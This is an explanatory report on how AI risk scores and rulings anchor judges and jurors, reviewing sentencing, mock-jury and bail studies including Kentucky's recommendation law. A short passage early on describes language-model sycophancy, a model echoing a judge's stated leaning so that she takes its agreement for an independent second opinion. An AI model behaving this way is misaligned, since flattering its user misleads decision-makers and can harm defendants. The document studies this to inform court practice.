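# How AI determinations can prejudice judges and juries, and how human input can bias the AI

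## How an earlier judgment can bias a later one

Courts have begun to put the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in front of the people who decide cases. In the United States, judges who set bail or pass sentence may see a score from COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment, two tools that estimate risks such as reoffending or missing a court date. Other judges work from a memo or draft ruling written by a language model. An AI determination is any such output that bears on the question the human must decide, whether it is a verdict, a score, a recommendation or a draft. Psychologists have known for half a century that seeing a number can bias a later judgment, and legal training offers little protection. People also influence AI systems, whose answers depend on who asks and how.

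Suppose a judge in a robbery case sees a printout that rates the defendant as having a "high probability of guilt" before she reads the testimony. In the testimony, an eyewitness who saw the robber from across a street at dusk says he was "fairly sure" it was the defendant. Having seen the printout, the judge may well read this as an identification, when she might otherwise have read it as doubt. She will find it hard to tell afterwards whether the printout changed her reading. It will be even harder for the defendant's lawyer, who may never have seen the printout.

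### Four biases

Anchoring occurs when a value or conclusion seen earlier pulls a later judgment towards it. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. People who had seen 10 answered 25 per cent, and people who had seen 65 answered 45 per cent (Collins 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*).

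Automation bias is narrower than anchoring. It means following an automated system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judging, describes it as over-reliance on automated advice where the judge should also consider other sources. A judge can show one bias without the other. If the printout in the robbery case is right, it may still have anchored the judge, but she has not shown automation bias. If instead she reads the testimony first, correctly concludes that the witness was mistaken, and then convicts because the output contradicts her conclusion, she shows automation bias but not anchoring, since she saw the output too late for it to affect how she read the testimony.

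A framing effect occurs when the wording of a question changes the answer, even though the facts and law are the same. A judge might ask a chatbot whether the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, or whether it leaves a reasonable doubt. If the chatbot answers "yes" to both questions on the same file, its contradictory answers show a framing effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list framing effects among the biases that experiments have found in human jurors and professional judges.

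Sycophancy, which affects only the AI, is a language model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed. A judge who types "I am inclined to convict; is my reasoning sound?" therefore gets more support for conviction than one who says she is inclined to acquit. Sycophancy can be hard to distinguish from framing, because a loaded question often reveals the asker's view. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping the question the same and varying only the stated opinion. The biases can also reinforce one another, as when a judge leans towards conviction, the model agrees with her, and she mistakes its agreement for a second opinion.

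### The dice experiment and the evidence around it

Striking evidence on anchoring in sentencing comes from a German study, *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), in which legal professionals chose a sentence after seeing an irrelevant number. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. Junior lawyers with some experience of criminal trials read the file of a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The dice were loaded so that the demand was either three or nine months. Playing the part of the judge, the lawyers then passed sentences of between one and twelve months on probation.

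Lawyers who had thrown the high number gave longer sentences, averaging about eight months compared with about five after a low throw. These figures come from the chart in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, which mislabels the months as years. Yet 79 per cent of the participants said the dice were irrelevant to their decision. In a companion experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience were told that the demand was a random number, and it still affected their sentences. Englich reports that across this line of research, experienced criminal lawyers were as susceptible as inexperienced ones. The experienced lawyers were more confident, but confidence was unrelated to how far the anchor had moved them.

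Englich favours an explanation called selective accessibility for why a number that nobody believes can still have an effect. To judge whether nine months is too high, a person briefly imagines that it is right, and so recalls the facts that would justify it. Those facts are then the easiest to remember when the person makes the real decision. A further experiment supports this: legal professionals sorted incriminating words about the shoplifting case much faster after a dice throw had given them a high demand than after it had given them a low one.

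According to a rival account, scale distortion, an anchor changes how people translate their beliefs into numbers but not the beliefs themselves. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, think the evidence does not favour either account. The difference matters for AI determinations. If scale distortion fully explains anchoring, an AI's recommended sentence might lengthen the judge's sentence, but an AI's rating of guilt would not change how she interprets an eyewitness's testimony. If the selective accessibility account is right, the rating would also affect how she interprets that testimony.

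One experiment points to the second possibility. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein gave 56 mock jurors a case in which a woman blamed a birth control pill for her ovarian cancer. As The Decision Lab reports it, jurors who saw a claim for $20,000 were 26.4 per cent confident that the defendant had caused the injury, while those who saw a claim for $5 million were 43.9 per cent confident. The amount demanded had affected what jurors believed about the cause, which is close to the effect one would fear from the printout, though 56 people is a small sample.

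Stronger evidence comes from Bystranowski and colleagues, who pooled 29 studies of numerical legal decisions with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. The difference was 0.58 between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none, and 0.91 between people who saw high and low anchors. Journals tend to publish striking results, and after an adjustment for this the figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62, which are still moderate effects. For comparison, the effect in the dice experiment, which had 52 participants, was 0.80. Professionals anchored slightly less than lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the anchor was legally relevant also made little difference.

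The pooled studies all concern amounts of money or lengths of time, so they do not directly test whether an anchor affects a verdict of guilty or not guilty. A much larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects from many fields. It finds a large effect overall, but reduced or even null effects when the anchor is a random number. This is a reason for less confidence in the dice result taken alone. It is less reassuring about AI determinations, because a risk score is presented as informative, which gives people a reason to rely on it that they did not have with the dice.

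### Measuring the pull

The standard measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge decides on 12 months before seeing an AI system's recommendation of 24, then passes a sentence of 15. She has moved 3 of the 12 months toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 3/12, or 0.25. It would be 0 if she had kept to 12 months and 1 if she had adopted the recommendation. A negative value means that she moved away from the advice, perhaps because she found it absurd.

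The ratio measures the share of the gap that she closed, not the harm to the defendant. A colleague who starts at 23 months, sees the same recommendation of 24 and adopts it scores 1, although this adds only one month. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined, even though the agreement may have made the judge much more confident.

In an AI-first order, where the human sees the AI determination before forming a judgment, nobody can compute the weight of advice, because the formula needs an estimate made before the advice was seen. The judge in the robbery case had no view of the defendant's guilt before she saw the printout. Asking her later what she would have thought without it does not solve the problem, since she may not recognize its influence. Most of the lawyers who threw the dice believed the number had not affected their sentence.

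Experimenters get around this by comparing groups. In the dice experiment, the two demands differed by six months and the average sentences by roughly three, so about half of the difference in the demands carried over to the sentences. But that is an average over 52 people, so it doesn't show whether a particular defendant's sentence would have been shorter with a lower demand, which is what he would want to know on appeal.

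### When advice becomes prejudice

An earlier judgment may still deserve some weight. People are supposed to change their minds when they hear something informative, and Collins objects to calling this a bias. He criticises a pair of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the AI model was 85 per cent accurate and chose the training examples to match. In the second experiment, its actual accuracy on the main task was around 60 per cent. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who didn't, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias.

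Collins replies that it was reasonable for the workers to trust the model, because the experimenters had given them grounds to. Relying on it also made them more accurate wherever it was right. Similarly, it is reasonable for a home buyer to start from the price of the house next door and adjust for an extra bedroom. Collins also argues that algorithms beat unaided humans in most statistical tasks, and that people who adjust an algorithm's answer tend to make it worse. If that holds in court, judges dismiss accurate risk scores more often than they rely too heavily on wrong ones.

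He seems right about the word "bias". The legal concern still applies, though, if prejudice means something narrower than influence. An AI determination prejudices a decision when it carries more weight than its accuracy warrants, or when it influences the decision in a way the parties cannot contest. Either can happen even when the judge acts reasonably. If a vendor tells her that a tool is 85 per cent accurate when the true figure is 60 per cent, she may reasonably rely on it, and the defendant still suffers prejudice.

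In simple cases one can work out how much weight accuracy warrants. Assume that there is a correct figure, that neither judge nor AI system tends to miss it in one direction, and that their errors are unrelated. Write H for the typical size of the judge's error and A for that of the system's. The expected squared error is then smallest when

weight of advice = H² / (H² + A²)

If the judge is typically off by 3 months and the system by 6, the best weight to give the system's estimate is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2. The judge who moved from 12 months to 15 was close to this, with a weight of 0.25, but one who moved to 21 gave the system far too much weight, at 0.75.

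This result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge's and the system's errors are unrelated. Both may rely on the same police report, and if the report is wrong, both will be wrong. With the error sizes unchanged, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the best weight for the system to zero, because the system is less accurate than the judge and adds no information she lacks. A judge who reads the system's printout and then the police report behind it, and feels that each confirms the other, has counted the same evidence twice.

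A bigger difficulty is that there is often no correct figure to measure against. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a missed court date or a new offence gives a fairly clear benchmark for a prediction, while the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award is hard to measure. The accuracy test therefore works reasonably well for risk scores but badly for sentences. Whether a defendant is guilty is a question of fact, but courts can seldom check the answer.

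That makes the second condition more important. A prosecutor states a sentencing demand in open court, so the defence can answer it. Nobody can answer a printout that only the judge has seen, and this would harm the defendant even if the printout were accurate. But a chance to answer a number does not remove its anchoring effect. In a study that Englich describes, defence lawyers read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months. Those who saw the higher demand recommended higher sentences for their own client, and none reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. Their recommendations then passed the prosecutor's influence on to the judges. Disclosure gives the parties a fair hearing about the AI determination, but the judge may still be influenced by the number.

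### The order of the two judgments

If disclosure doesn't remove the AI determination's influence, the remaining option is to change when the judge sees it. In a human-first order, she first records a provisional judgment that she can revise later. She therefore interprets the eyewitness's "fairly sure" before the AI determination can influence her. Recording her first estimate also makes it possible to calculate the weight of advice.

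Englich reports some evidence that order matters this much. In the shoplifting case, when the prosecution spoke first, the sentence depended, as usual, on whether it demanded three or nine months. When the defence spoke first and always demanded one month, the prosecution's demand had no anchoring effect. Later experiments have varied when mock judges see the AI's view.

However, the defence's number may have become the new anchor, and a judge's own provisional judgment could become one too. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge’s brain with science* reports an experiment in which judges who had themselves denied a defendant bail were almost three times more likely to convict than judges who learned that a colleague had denied it. They seem to have read the rest of the case in light of their earlier decision. Having judges decide before they see the AI's determination may therefore reduce undue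 deference to the machine but make them too attached to their first impression. Which is worse presumably depends on how good the machine is.

Even if the judge reaches her view before consulting a chatbot, she can still bias the AI. She may well tell it what she thinks, and a sycophantic model will agree. To prevent bias in both directions, the judge and the AI must each reach a conclusion without seeing the other's, and the two should be compared only afterward. In practice, the court would need to keep the AI's opinion sealed until the judge has recorded her own. Even then, the two judgments may not be independent, because both could rest on the same mistaken police report and agree on a wrong conclusion.

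## Mock judges shown an AI verdict before or after deciding

A defendant's outcome depends on the judge's final decision, not on the provisional judgment she records before seeing the AI determination. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured both in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They gave mock judges criminal cases with an AI's rating of the defendant's guilt, and varied whether they saw the rating before or after giving their own judgment. Judging first kept the AI's errors out of the provisional judgment, but did much less to keep them out of the final one.

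The experiments imitate RisCanvi, a tool that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. An official sees the tool's rating and then confirms or modifies it, without having to state her own view. Agudo and colleagues suspected the rating would act as an anchor. They asked about guilt instead of reoffending because they thought lay people could judge a past act more easily than predict a future one.

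### Three cases and one wrong rating

The participants in the first experiment were 150 Spanish adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each read three cases (a homicide, a threat and a trespass) with seven witness testimonies per case, all pointing to the same verdict. Other people had already rated how strongly each testimony suggested guilt or innocence. Five of the seven were clear and two were more ambiguous.

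The experimenters used these ratings to set the correct answer for each case. Participants judged the probability of guilt to be high, medium or low. "High" was correct if the testimonies pointed to guilt, "low" was correct if they pointed to innocence, and "medium" was always an error.

The AI was fictitious. It rated the probability of guilt as high or low and gave no reasons. It agreed with the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The experimenters did not tell participants how accurate it was.

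The AI-first group saw the AI's rating straight after the testimonies and chose whether to confirm or modify it. They then gave their own judgment on a new screen that didn't show the rating. The human-first group did these two steps in reverse order, so only they gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating.

When the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of the human-first group judged the case correctly before seeing its rating, compared with 36.8 per cent of the AI-first group, who judged the case after seeing it. The rating had a large effect on the AI-first group even though it had disappeared from the screen by the time they answered and the instructions asked for their own judgment.

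When the AI was right, the AI-first group did better, with 63.2 per cent correct against 35.1 per cent of the human-first group. The human-first group had not yet seen any rating, so the AI did not cause its score to fall from 66.2 per cent in the cases where the AI was wrong. The score is lower because it counts only people who were correct in both of the cases where the AI was right. If a person had the same chance of being correct in each case and the two cases were unrelated, these scores correspond to about 59 per cent correct per case for the human-first group and 80 per cent for the AI-first group. Seeing a right rating first therefore raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points per case, while seeing a wrong one first lowered it by 29.

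Across the three cases, the AI-first group averaged about 1.96 correct judgments and the human-first group 1.85. Seeing the AI verdict first made people more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong, but did not make them less accurate overall. On these rough figures, the AI-first order raises accuracy if the AI is right more than about 60 per cent of the time, which fits Collins's argument that relying on a fairly accurate model can be sensible. But the defendant in the third case still suffers from the error, and he might well have been judged correctly without the AI.

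The wrong rating always came last, which is a weakness of the design. By then participants had seen the AI agree with the evidence twice, so they had some reason to trust it. The experiment cannot show how much the same error would have affected their decisions in the first case.

### What the human-first group did next

The human-first group then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify their own. The number who were correct fell from 49 of 74 to 32 (43.2 per cent). In the AI-first group, 34.2 per cent were correct with the rating in front of them. The human-first group had lost about two-thirds of its 29-point lead, and the remaining 9 points were not statistically significant. With groups this small, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 25, so the human-first order may still have helped somewhat.

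Few of the people who abandoned their correct answers adopted the AI's answer instead, which suggests that most were not deferring to it. Only 25 of the 150 participants confirmed the AI's wrong rating or chose the same one themselves. There were only three options, so everyone who was neither correct nor in agreement with the AI must have chosen "medium". The third row below shows these numbers, calculated by subtraction.

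| Case with a wrong AI rating | Human-first (74 people) | AI-first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the rating on screen | 49 (66.2%) | 28 (36.8%) |
| Correct with the rating on screen | 32 (43.2%) | 26 (34.2%) |
| "Medium" with the rating on screen | 32 (43.2%) | 35 (46.1%) |
| Same answer as the AI | 10 (13.5%) | 15 (19.7%) |

So the wrong rating typically caused doubt. Measuring an AI's influence by how often people adopt its answer would miss this effect. Five in six participants would count as having resisted the error, although most of them were still not correct.

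It may be reasonable to answer "medium" when the AI disagrees with the testimonies. Suppose the testimonies leave a participant 90 per cent sure that the defendant is guilty, or odds of 9 to 1. An AI that is right two-thirds of the time then rates the probability of guilt as low. If its errors are unrelated to hers, that rating is twice as likely for an innocent defendant as for a guilty one, so the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent. She should still answer "high". But if she believes the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds fall to 1 to 1, and "medium" is the right answer. The participants had no accuracy figure and had just seen the AI get two cases right, so they may have been reasonable to trust it this much. The rating would still have prejudiced their judgments, because the AI was right only two-thirds of the time.

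Counting "medium" as an error also makes more sense in the experiment than in a criminal trial, where a judge who thinks guilt only moderately probable has to acquit. Moving from "low" to "medium" therefore doesn't change the verdict for an innocent defendant, while moving from "high" to "medium" acquits a guilty one. Neither shift convicts an innocent person, although the ten people in the human-first group who ended up agreeing with the AI could have done so. Defendants are less protected in a bail hearing, where a judge who sees a medium risk may well set stricter conditions than one who sees a low risk.

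### Nine clearer cases

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, most of them from Mexico or Spain, and this time registered their plan in advance. Each participant judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them but never in the first. To test whether a wrong rating would mislead people even when the answer was obvious, they removed the ambiguous testimonies, leaving five in each case that pointed clearly one way.

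When judging guilt without the rating on screen, participants now used a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). The averages were as follows.

| Testimonies point to | AI rating | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

A wrong rating moved the AI-first group's judgments 9 or 10 points in the wrong direction, and both differences were statistically significant. On average the group still leaned towards the correct verdict, but less strongly.

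A correct AI rating moved judgments only 2 to 3.5 points in the right direction, and neither difference was significant on its own. Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct AI support is less beneficial than it may seem. That is probably too strong, because their combined test of the two differences was significant, which suggests a small benefit. More importantly, even a perfect AI would add little for someone who has read five clear testimonies. In a closely contested trial, a correct AI could help far more, and an incorrect one could do far more harm. Agudo and colleagues also expect that more people would have followed the AI if the testimonies had been more ambiguous.

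The final answers again showed little benefit from deciding first. With the AI's wrong rating on screen, 31.3 per cent of the human-first group were correct in all three cases, against 29.5 per cent of the AI-first group. (Someone who is correct two-thirds of the time would get three unrelated cases right about 30 per cent of the time, so these figures are not as low as they look.) In the human-first group, 21.1 per cent adopted the AI's wrong answer at least once, against 24.2 per cent of the AI-first group.

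It is harder here to tell how much accuracy the human-first group lost when they saw the rating, because their provisional and final judgments are not directly comparable. They gave the first on a 100-point scale and the second by choosing between high, medium and low. Some people may also change their answer simply because they are asked again, and neither experiment included a group who judged the same case twice without any AI to measure this.

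The screen design may also have undermined the human-first order. At the second step, participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating rather than keep or change their own judgment. This made the AI's answer the default and gave the provisional judgment no role in the final decision. Judges might retreat to "medium" less often if a court told them that their recorded decision stands unless they give reasons for changing it. Agudo and colleagues don't test this, but they suggest that the AI should offer only a second opinion and that a third person should settle any disagreement.

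### Studies that ask people to predict reoffending

In other experiments, people predict whether a real defendant will commit a new offence or miss a court date, and researchers check the predictions against official records. The tools are real statistical models with naturally occurring errors, whereas Agudo and colleagues deliberately added errors to easy cases.

Some of this work supports having people decide first. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked online workers to predict the behaviour of defendants awaiting trial and of people applying for loans. According to Agudo and colleagues, predictions about defendants were most accurate when people gave an estimate, saw the tool's estimate and then gave another. They were less accurate when people saw the tool's estimate first or not at all. But participants could not tell how accurate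 the tool was, or how accurate they were themselves, in any of the arrangements Green and Chen tried, and they did not rely on the tool more when it performed better.

Agudo and colleagues also describe a study in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues found a similar advantage in answering first. Participants had to identify which ingredient in a dish had the most carbohydrate. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, those who answered before seeing it did better, and followed it less, than those who saw it first. Answering first did not entirely remove the AI's influence.

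Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) found something quite different in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. They gave 531 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, short profiles of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. The workers estimated the probability that police would arrest each person again within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. After 14 practice cases with feedback, they judged 25 with the help of a tool that was accurate about 66 per cent of the time. Some saw the tool's estimate alongside the profile, while others recorded provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing it.

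The estimates of those who saw the tool first differed from the tool's by 16.1 percentage points on average, compared with 13.3 points for the final estimates of those who had decided first. This is the opposite of what we would expect if an early estimate acts as a stronger anchor. When people in the human-first group revised, their average weight of advice was 0.37. Yet accuracy was almost identical, at 57.4 per cent in the AI-first group and 57.6 per cent in the human-first group.

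Fogliato and colleagues suggest this has to do with agency. Someone who has already given her own answer has shown that she is doing the work, and may feel free to accept help. Someone who sees the tool's answer first may want to give a different one to show that she isn't just copying it. They also consider whether people in the human-first group trusted the tool more because they could see how close it was to their own estimates, but these participants did not report greater trust. The agency explanation is plausible, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it. If it's right, a judge who has recorded a provisional judgment may feel she has done her duty and become easier to persuade.

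This result partly agrees with that of Agudo and colleagues. Before the human-first workers saw the tool's estimates, their own estimates were 16 per cent further from the tool's than the AI-first workers' were. Both studies found that people who had not seen the AI's answer judged more independently, and that they lost much of this independence once they saw it. The studies differ mainly in how the AI affected accuracy. Agudo and colleagues singled out the cases where the AI was wrong, so moving towards its answer always made people less accurate. In the Pennsylvania study the tool was better than most participants, so moving towards its answer could make them more or less accurate.

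"Anchoring" can also refer to two different comparisons, one between seeing a score earlier or later and one between seeing a lower or higher score. A score's value can strongly influence people even if the timing makes little difference. Fogliato and colleagues say that their participants did not anchor, meaning that seeing the tool's estimate first did not bring their final estimates closer to it. They did not test whether a different estimate would have led to a different answer. Other researchers have tested this by lowering real COMPAS scores by three points for one group and raising them by three for another, within the limits of a ten-point scale. Participants who saw the lower scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and those who saw the higher scores rated the same defendants at 5.96.

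How much influence a study finds also depends on how people are asked to answer. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 people predicted whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. They answered yes or no, saw the prediction of a program that they knew to be 68 per cent accurate, and answered again. They changed only 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 per cent, but most of their first answers already agreed with the program. Where they disagreed, they switched to its answer in 340 of 1,458 cases, or 23 per cent. Yes-or-no answers also don't show smaller changes, such as a shift from 80 per cent sure to 60. When Fogliato and colleagues collected both yes-or-no predictions and probabilities, they found that people changed only 10 per cent of their yes-or-no predictions but moved their probabilities substantially.

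Agudo and colleagues suggest that participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment resisted the program partly because they had already committed to an answer. That may be so, but everyone answered before seeing the program's prediction, so there is no AI-first group for comparison. The program's stated accuracy of 68 per cent could also explain the resistance, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that participants became more confident when the program agreed with them, which could make someone surer of a wrong answer.

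The influence may also depend on the defendant's race. According to Agudo and colleagues, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that people followed a tool more readily when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Fogliato and colleagues looked for a similar racial difference in their own data and found none. Until someone explains the discrepancy, one shouldn't assume that an average effect applies equally to all defendants.

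### Lay participants as stand-ins for judges

All of these experiments used lay people. Agudo and colleagues defend this by citing Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) as evidence that lay people and professionals behave alike. But Green and Chen are more cautious in that paper about applying their results to public servants, and describe what would follow "if these observed behaviors occur in practice". In *The Principles and Limits*, they warn that their results do not directly indicate how judges or loan officers use risk assessments.

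Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that lay people are preferable to judges as participants. Judges differ in their courts, their attitudes to bail and their experience with risk tools, and any of these differences could distort a comparison. This isn't a very convincing reason to avoid judges, because an experimenter could randomly assign them to see the AI verdict before or after deciding, as she does with lay people. The greater obstacle is probably recruiting enough judges.

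Lurie and Mulligan (2020) argue in *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* that using online workers in place of judges is a serious mistake. Online workers lack a judge's training, professional identity and place in an organisation, all of which affect how a judge uses a tool. They cite research in which professionals were less inclined than other people to take advice, especially from a machine. If that holds for judges, experiments on online workers overstate the AI's influence. Lurie and Mulligan also point out that judges may depart from a risk score for good reasons. Judges are consistently lenient towards young defendants, although youth is a strong predictor of rearrest. An experiment that measures only predictive accuracy would count this leniency as a mistake.

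In Fogliato and colleagues' data, Pennsylvania courts imprisoned 68 per cent of people charged with drug felonies but only 21 per cent of those charged with drug misdemeanours, which are less serious. The rearrest rates were almost the same, at 47 and 45 per cent. The judges were evidently responding to the seriousness of the offence, which has little bearing on the risk of rearrest. An AI that changed their estimates of risk might therefore hardly change their sentences. Even so, Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges made much the same risk predictions as their lay participants.

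The experiments on guilt are less exposed to this objection, because deciding whether testimony establishes guilt is part of a judge's job. But judges may not respond to the same things as other people. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) describes an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The judges were influenced by how sympathetically the case portrayed the defendant, while students who decided the same appeal were influenced by precedent instead. Testing only the students would have led to the wrong conclusion about the judges, and the difference may be the opposite of what a researcher would expect.

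Replacing the online workers with judges would not solve everything either. Lurie and Mulligan cite a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni, who gave judges short written bail cases and also observed the same judges in court. Factors such as a prior criminal record swayed the judges' decisions in the written cases, but in court they almost always followed the district attorney's recommendation. Having judges decide before they see the AI's verdict might therefore seem very effective in a study using written cases but matter little in a busy courtroom where the judge is used to following someone else's advice.

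In the Pennsylvania study, half of all assessments took ten seconds or less. A judge who has heard a trial over several days has far more to base her first view on and may hold it more firmly. But judges handling bail hearings can be very short of time, so the difference may not be large there.

Agudo and colleagues contrast their participants, few of whom adopted a wrong rating, with Catalan officials, who reportedly disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the laboratory figure covers only cases where the AI was wrong. The Catalan figure covers every rating, including those an official working alone would have agreed with, so it does not show how often officials follow the tool against the evidence.

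Lay experiments are still useful evidence about how people use advice in general. Professionals anchored almost as much as lay people in the pooled studies of legal decisions, so there is little reason to assume that judges are immune. A judge who sees a wrong AI determination before deciding will probably sometimes read the evidence differently, and one who sees it afterward may still change her mind. These experiments can't show how often this happens in real courts. Their results may apply better to jurors, who are also lay people, although real jurors hear the evidence in person and decide together.

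Nobody seems to have published a replication that compares the two orders using professional judges or a language model's reasoned advice. The fictitious AI gave only a rating. An AI that cites the testimony and explains its conclusion could be more persuasive when it is wrong, but it would also give a judge something to check. Such an experiment should record both the provisional and the final judgments. If Agudo and colleagues had measured only the provisional judgments, the human-first order would have looked like a nearly complete remedy.

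## Risk scores shown to judges at bail and sentencing

Bail hearings involve real judges and defendants, but unlike the laboratory cases, they have no known right answers. The best evidence comes from Kentucky and from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in otherwise similar ones. In both places the recommendations changed some decisions, although judges often rejected them. The reasons for these changes are much less clear.

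### How a score reaches the judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points formula. Its developers fitted a statistical model to about 750,000 past cases and turned the results into whole-number weights for nine factors, which cover the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record but not race or sex. The weights produce a 1-to-6 score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

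Such tools predict moderately well. In a review of six pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a random defendant who went on to offend or miss court had a 64 to 73 per cent chance of getting a higher risk score than a random defendant who didn't. With random scoring, the chance would be 50 per cent.

A second step turns the scores into advice. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, describes how local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose what to recommend for each combination of scores. The same defendant could therefore be recommended for release in one county and money bail in another. A judge who treats the recommendation purely as a finding about the defendant overlooks the policy choice it includes about how much risk to accept.

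In Dane County, court staff looked up the defendant's record, calculated the scores and gave the judge a printout. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers. In Kentucky, which used its own tool, a court officer interviewed the defendant and then telephoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes. Both procedures were AI-first, meaning that judges received the score before deciding, and nobody recorded what they would have done without it.

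### Kentucky's recommendation of leniency

Since 1976, Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* The version in force from March 2011 gave each defendant up to 24 points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges heard the risk level but not the points.

In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The risk formula stayed the same, so most judges received a recommendation in addition to a prediction they already had. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to study about 131,000 bail decisions. Compared with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to get bail without money, from a starting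 rate of 31 per cent.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point line, who are nearly alike except that only those below it got the recommendation. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for those below the line and "high" for those above it, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is the remaining 6.2 percentage points. This is a relative increase of about 40 per cent, since 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

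The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been responding to the level itself. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright puts the recommendation's effect at 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. An earlier version (Albright 2024) put it at 50 per cent, a figure that other researchers have quoted.

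Even after this increase, judges required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended that they shouldn't. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the Kentucky reform had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tool. The incarceration finding need not conflict with Albright's result, because many of the people who avoided money bail might otherwise have paid it and gone home.

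### Anchoring, learning and cover from blame

Suppose a Kentucky judge would have required $1,000 from a defendant, but hears "moderate risk, release recommended" on a call and releases him without payment. She may have anchored on the recommendation and interpreted the rest of the call with release in mind. She may have overestimated his risk and used the score to correct her estimate. Or she may think he is as risky as before, but feel safer releasing him because she can point to the recommendation if he reoffends. The court record looks the same in all three cases.

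The difference affects what a court should do. Asking the judge to record a provisional judgment before she sees the recommendation might reduce anchoring, and it shouldn't stop her from learning from the recommendation, which is the purpose of giving it to her. But it would do little to stop her from following the recommendation to avoid blame, since she could cite it in her defense whether she saw it before or after making up her mind.

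Albright sets out the blame explanation in a simple model. Let p be the probability that the defendant offends or misses court if the judge doesn't require money, and B the cost to her of the resulting blame. Let q be the probability that money bail keeps him in jail, and K the cost to her of jailing him. She will prefer not to require money when

p × B < q × K, or equivalently p < qK/B

If q is 0.5, K is 1 and B is 4, the judge releases defendants without money bail when their risk is below 12.5 per cent. If the recommendation halves the blame, so that B is 2, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. She now requires no money bail from a defendant with a 20 per cent risk, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

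Most judges already knew the risk levels, so the Kentucky law should have had almost no effect if recommendations worked only by informing judges. Albright also found that, for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the chance of avoiding money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges hardly need a formula to see that these people are low-risk, so this is good evidence that the law didn't work mainly by giving judges new information.

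Albright's comparison is weaker evidence for blame as the explanation, because it doesn't separate blame from anchoring or obedience. Anchoring would also make a recommendation influence judges who learn nothing from it. So would obedience, since the legislature had told judges what it wanted and they now had to give a reason for departing from it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

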